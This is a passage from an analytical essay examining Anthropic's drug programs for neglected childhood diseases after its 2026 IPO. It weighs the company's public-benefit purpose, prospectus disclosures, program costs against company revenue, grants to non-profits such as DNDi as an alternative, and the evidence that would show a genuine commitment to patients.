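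Anthropic might instead see the programs as an illustration of its purpose. A medicine for a fatal childhood disease would be a concrete example of AI benefiting humanity, and far easier to understand than a faster way of checking documents. One or two successes would be enough for that. The muscular dystrophy programs would be an imperfect example, though, because Claude's work for Mithril was mostly administrative, and a team at Sanofi had already built a similar antibody. A program in which Claude found the treatment idea or designed the molecule would be a better example.

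Helping these patients could also be worthwhile even if it has little to do with developing AI. Delaware companies may give money to charity, and the directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people their company materially affects. Children in an Anthropic trial would surely be among those people, so the board would have to consider their interests before, for example, ending the supply of a drug that was helping them. But Anthropic had no such relationship with the children before it bought Mithril, so this duty cannot have been why it chose their diseases.

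The legal purpose is therefore a stronger reason to run drug programs in general than to run these two in particular. The choice of neglected diseases makes more sense as a good separate from that purpose, with the added commercial advantage of keeping Anthropic out of its customers' markets.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic presents drug discovery mainly as a market for Claude. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that customers, biotech partners and "our own researchers" use Claude to develop drugs. Anthropic expects worldwide spending on pharmaceuticals to exceed $2 trillion in 2026. It says it hired industry experts, built a molecular biology lab and bought Coefficient Bio "to build the best tools for the industry". It does not list Mithril, which it had already bought.

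Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic expresses more ambitious hopes, including curing cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases. Turner quotes that passage, along with an admission that pursuing AI's wider benefits is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". Neglected diseases are a clear case of this tension.

The risks that reporters picked out of the prospectus mostly apply to AI in general. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Turner quotes another passage, in which Anthropic says that people could misuse AI to design biological weapons.

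pharmaphorum mentions no budget, expected revenue or specific risks for the in-house drug programs. That would not be surprising even in a thorough prospectus. US companies have to tell investors what a reasonable person would consider important in deciding whether to buy shares, and two preclinical programs may be too small to qualify. Anthropic's ordinary financial reports may never show what it spends on them. The statement on its public benefit would be a more natural place for that figure, if the board chose to include it.

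### Sales and reputation

CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) presents curing diseases as Anthropic's plan for showing its new shareholders growth and profits. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that Amodei promised in a video for investors during the share offering that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade. In his 2024 essay, he had warned that AI companies talking about the technology's benefits can sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from its dangers.

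An antibody developed with a commercial motive is just as useful to a child who needs it. Delaware created the public benefit corporation so that directors could pursue profit and a public benefit together. A profitable business might also fund this work more steadily than donors, who have cut their funding for neglected diseases in recent years.

Anthropic's motive could affect how long it keeps funding the programs. If it mainly wants to improve Claude and show what Claude can do, it may have most of what it wants before human trials begin. By then its scientists will have designed and tested molecules, managed laboratories and prepared documents for the FDA. The trials cost much more, and Anthropic may learn less from them per dollar.

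### Small programs at a very rich company

No one prominent makes the objection about scale, but it is easy to check. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together, the two sales raised $117.6 billion before fees, on top of the $131 billion the company already had. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day.

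| Possible spending, in 2026 dollars | Cost | Share of $117.6 billion | Time to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preclinical work on two typical drugs | $24 million | 0.02% | About 3 hours |
| Expected human trials for two rare-disease candidates | $268 million | 0.23% | About a day and a half |
| Direct preclinical work on 100 typical drugs | $1.2 billion | 1.0% | About six and a half days |

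These costs come from the earlier estimates of $12 million for direct preclinical work and $134 million for the expected trials of each candidate. Anthropic's actual costs could easily be twice as high, but they would still be tiny compared with the company's resources. Anthropic reportedly paid more for Coefficient Bio than the expected trials of both muscular dystrophy drugs would cost.

Anthropic has other uses for its money, including the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz estimates it has promised to spend on computing. The loss of more than $80.7 billion that pharmaphorum reports for the first half of the year is less of a constraint than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, it came from an accounting adjustment as the company's stock rose, and Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

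Two small programs may also be a sensible start. Some experiments have to wait for mice to mature, which more money would not speed up, and a team new to drug development could waste a lot by starting 50 programs at once. This argument for starting small will be weaker in a few years. If a few people can by then run ten or twenty programs, as Kauderer-Abrams expects, and Anthropic still has only two for neglected diseases, the reason will probably be its limited interest in them.

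### Would grants help more patients?

Anthropic could have given the same money to a non-profit developer such as DNDi. No critic in the coverage of the drug programs makes this comparison, but it is a fair test of the claim to put patients first. DNDi estimates that developing an entirely new drug costs €60 million to €190 million, including failures. The $268 million for two sets of human trials might pay for one to four new drugs for tropical diseases.

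Suppose $134 million could either bring an antibody to 1,000 children with LAMA2 disease or bring a new drug for a tropical disease to 100,000 people a year for ten years. Excluding the cost of making and delivering the drugs, that is $134,000 per child or $134 per person with the tropical disease. A child with severe LAMA2 disease might gain decades of life, much more than most people gain from treatment for an infection, but each child would have to benefit a thousand times as much as each person with the tropical disease for the two choices to do equal good.

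The example is invented and favours the grant. For a tropical disease that now has few patients, such as sleeping sickness, the cost per patient could be close to the cost for LAMA2 disease.

A grant might also make more difference. DNDi has had to cut its research spending, so it presumably has promising work that it cannot afford. Mithril already had money from Atlas Venture and might have reached the same stage without Anthropic. Anthropic's contribution is only what the programs would not have achieved without it.

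On the other hand, almost any rich donor can give money, but few can offer AI models and the engineers who build them. If Anthropic learns to develop drugs more cheaply and shares its methods, DNDi could benefit as well. Anthropic could also give more money to other organisations without closing its own programs. Its partnership with the Gates Foundation already supports other organisations' work on diseases of poverty.

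Anthropic's legal purpose does little to encourage a cash grant for a clinical trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because such a grant has almost no connection to developing AI. The directors could still approve it. But a drug program that uses Claude has some connection, so they would find the program easier to justify in a report on the company's public benefit, even if the grant would help more people.

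### Concerns about AI safety

Anthropic's legal purpose is the *responsible* development of AI, and a successful drug would not show that the company had met that standard. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. These criticisms are not about the drug programs, and they would be just as strong if both antibodies worked.

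Anthropic has not presented the programs as a response to these concerns, and they cost too little to take much money away from safety research. They relate more closely to the concerns by teaching Claude about biology. The more it learns, the more important Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse become.

Amodei's 2024 argument justifies a safety-minded company putting some of its effort into neglected diseases only if the work produces treatments nobody else would have made, so it would not justify programs that served only to advertise Claude.

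### Evidence that would show a real benefit

Anthropic could do several things in the next few years that would cost it something and help patients, whether or not its business benefited.

| Evidence | Convincing | Much less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Published data | Full results of the repeated mouse experiment, even if the antibody fails | A summary of the best result |
| Licensing terms | A contract that returns the drug to Anthropic or a charity if the buyer stops developing it | The name of the buyer and the size of the payment |
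| Access commitments | Binding limits on price and a duty to keep supplying patients | A general promise to make the drug affordable |
| Funding after a setback | Money for another neglected disease after a program fails | New programs announced after a success |

The data should come first, since Mithril's team already plans to repeat the mouse experiment with a better design. Publishing a failure would help other researchers avoid the same mistake. It would also be awkward for a newly listed company that has promised investors great things in medicine. For that reason, it would be stronger evidence of the company's priorities than publishing a success.

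If the repeated experiment shows that the antibody does not work, Anthropic should stop developing it, because a useless drug would not help sick children. It could then fund a better treatment for the same disease, or give its data and antibodies to researchers who want to continue. Moving the team to cancer drugs instead would suggest that Anthropic had chosen neglected diseases mainly as a convenient place to learn.
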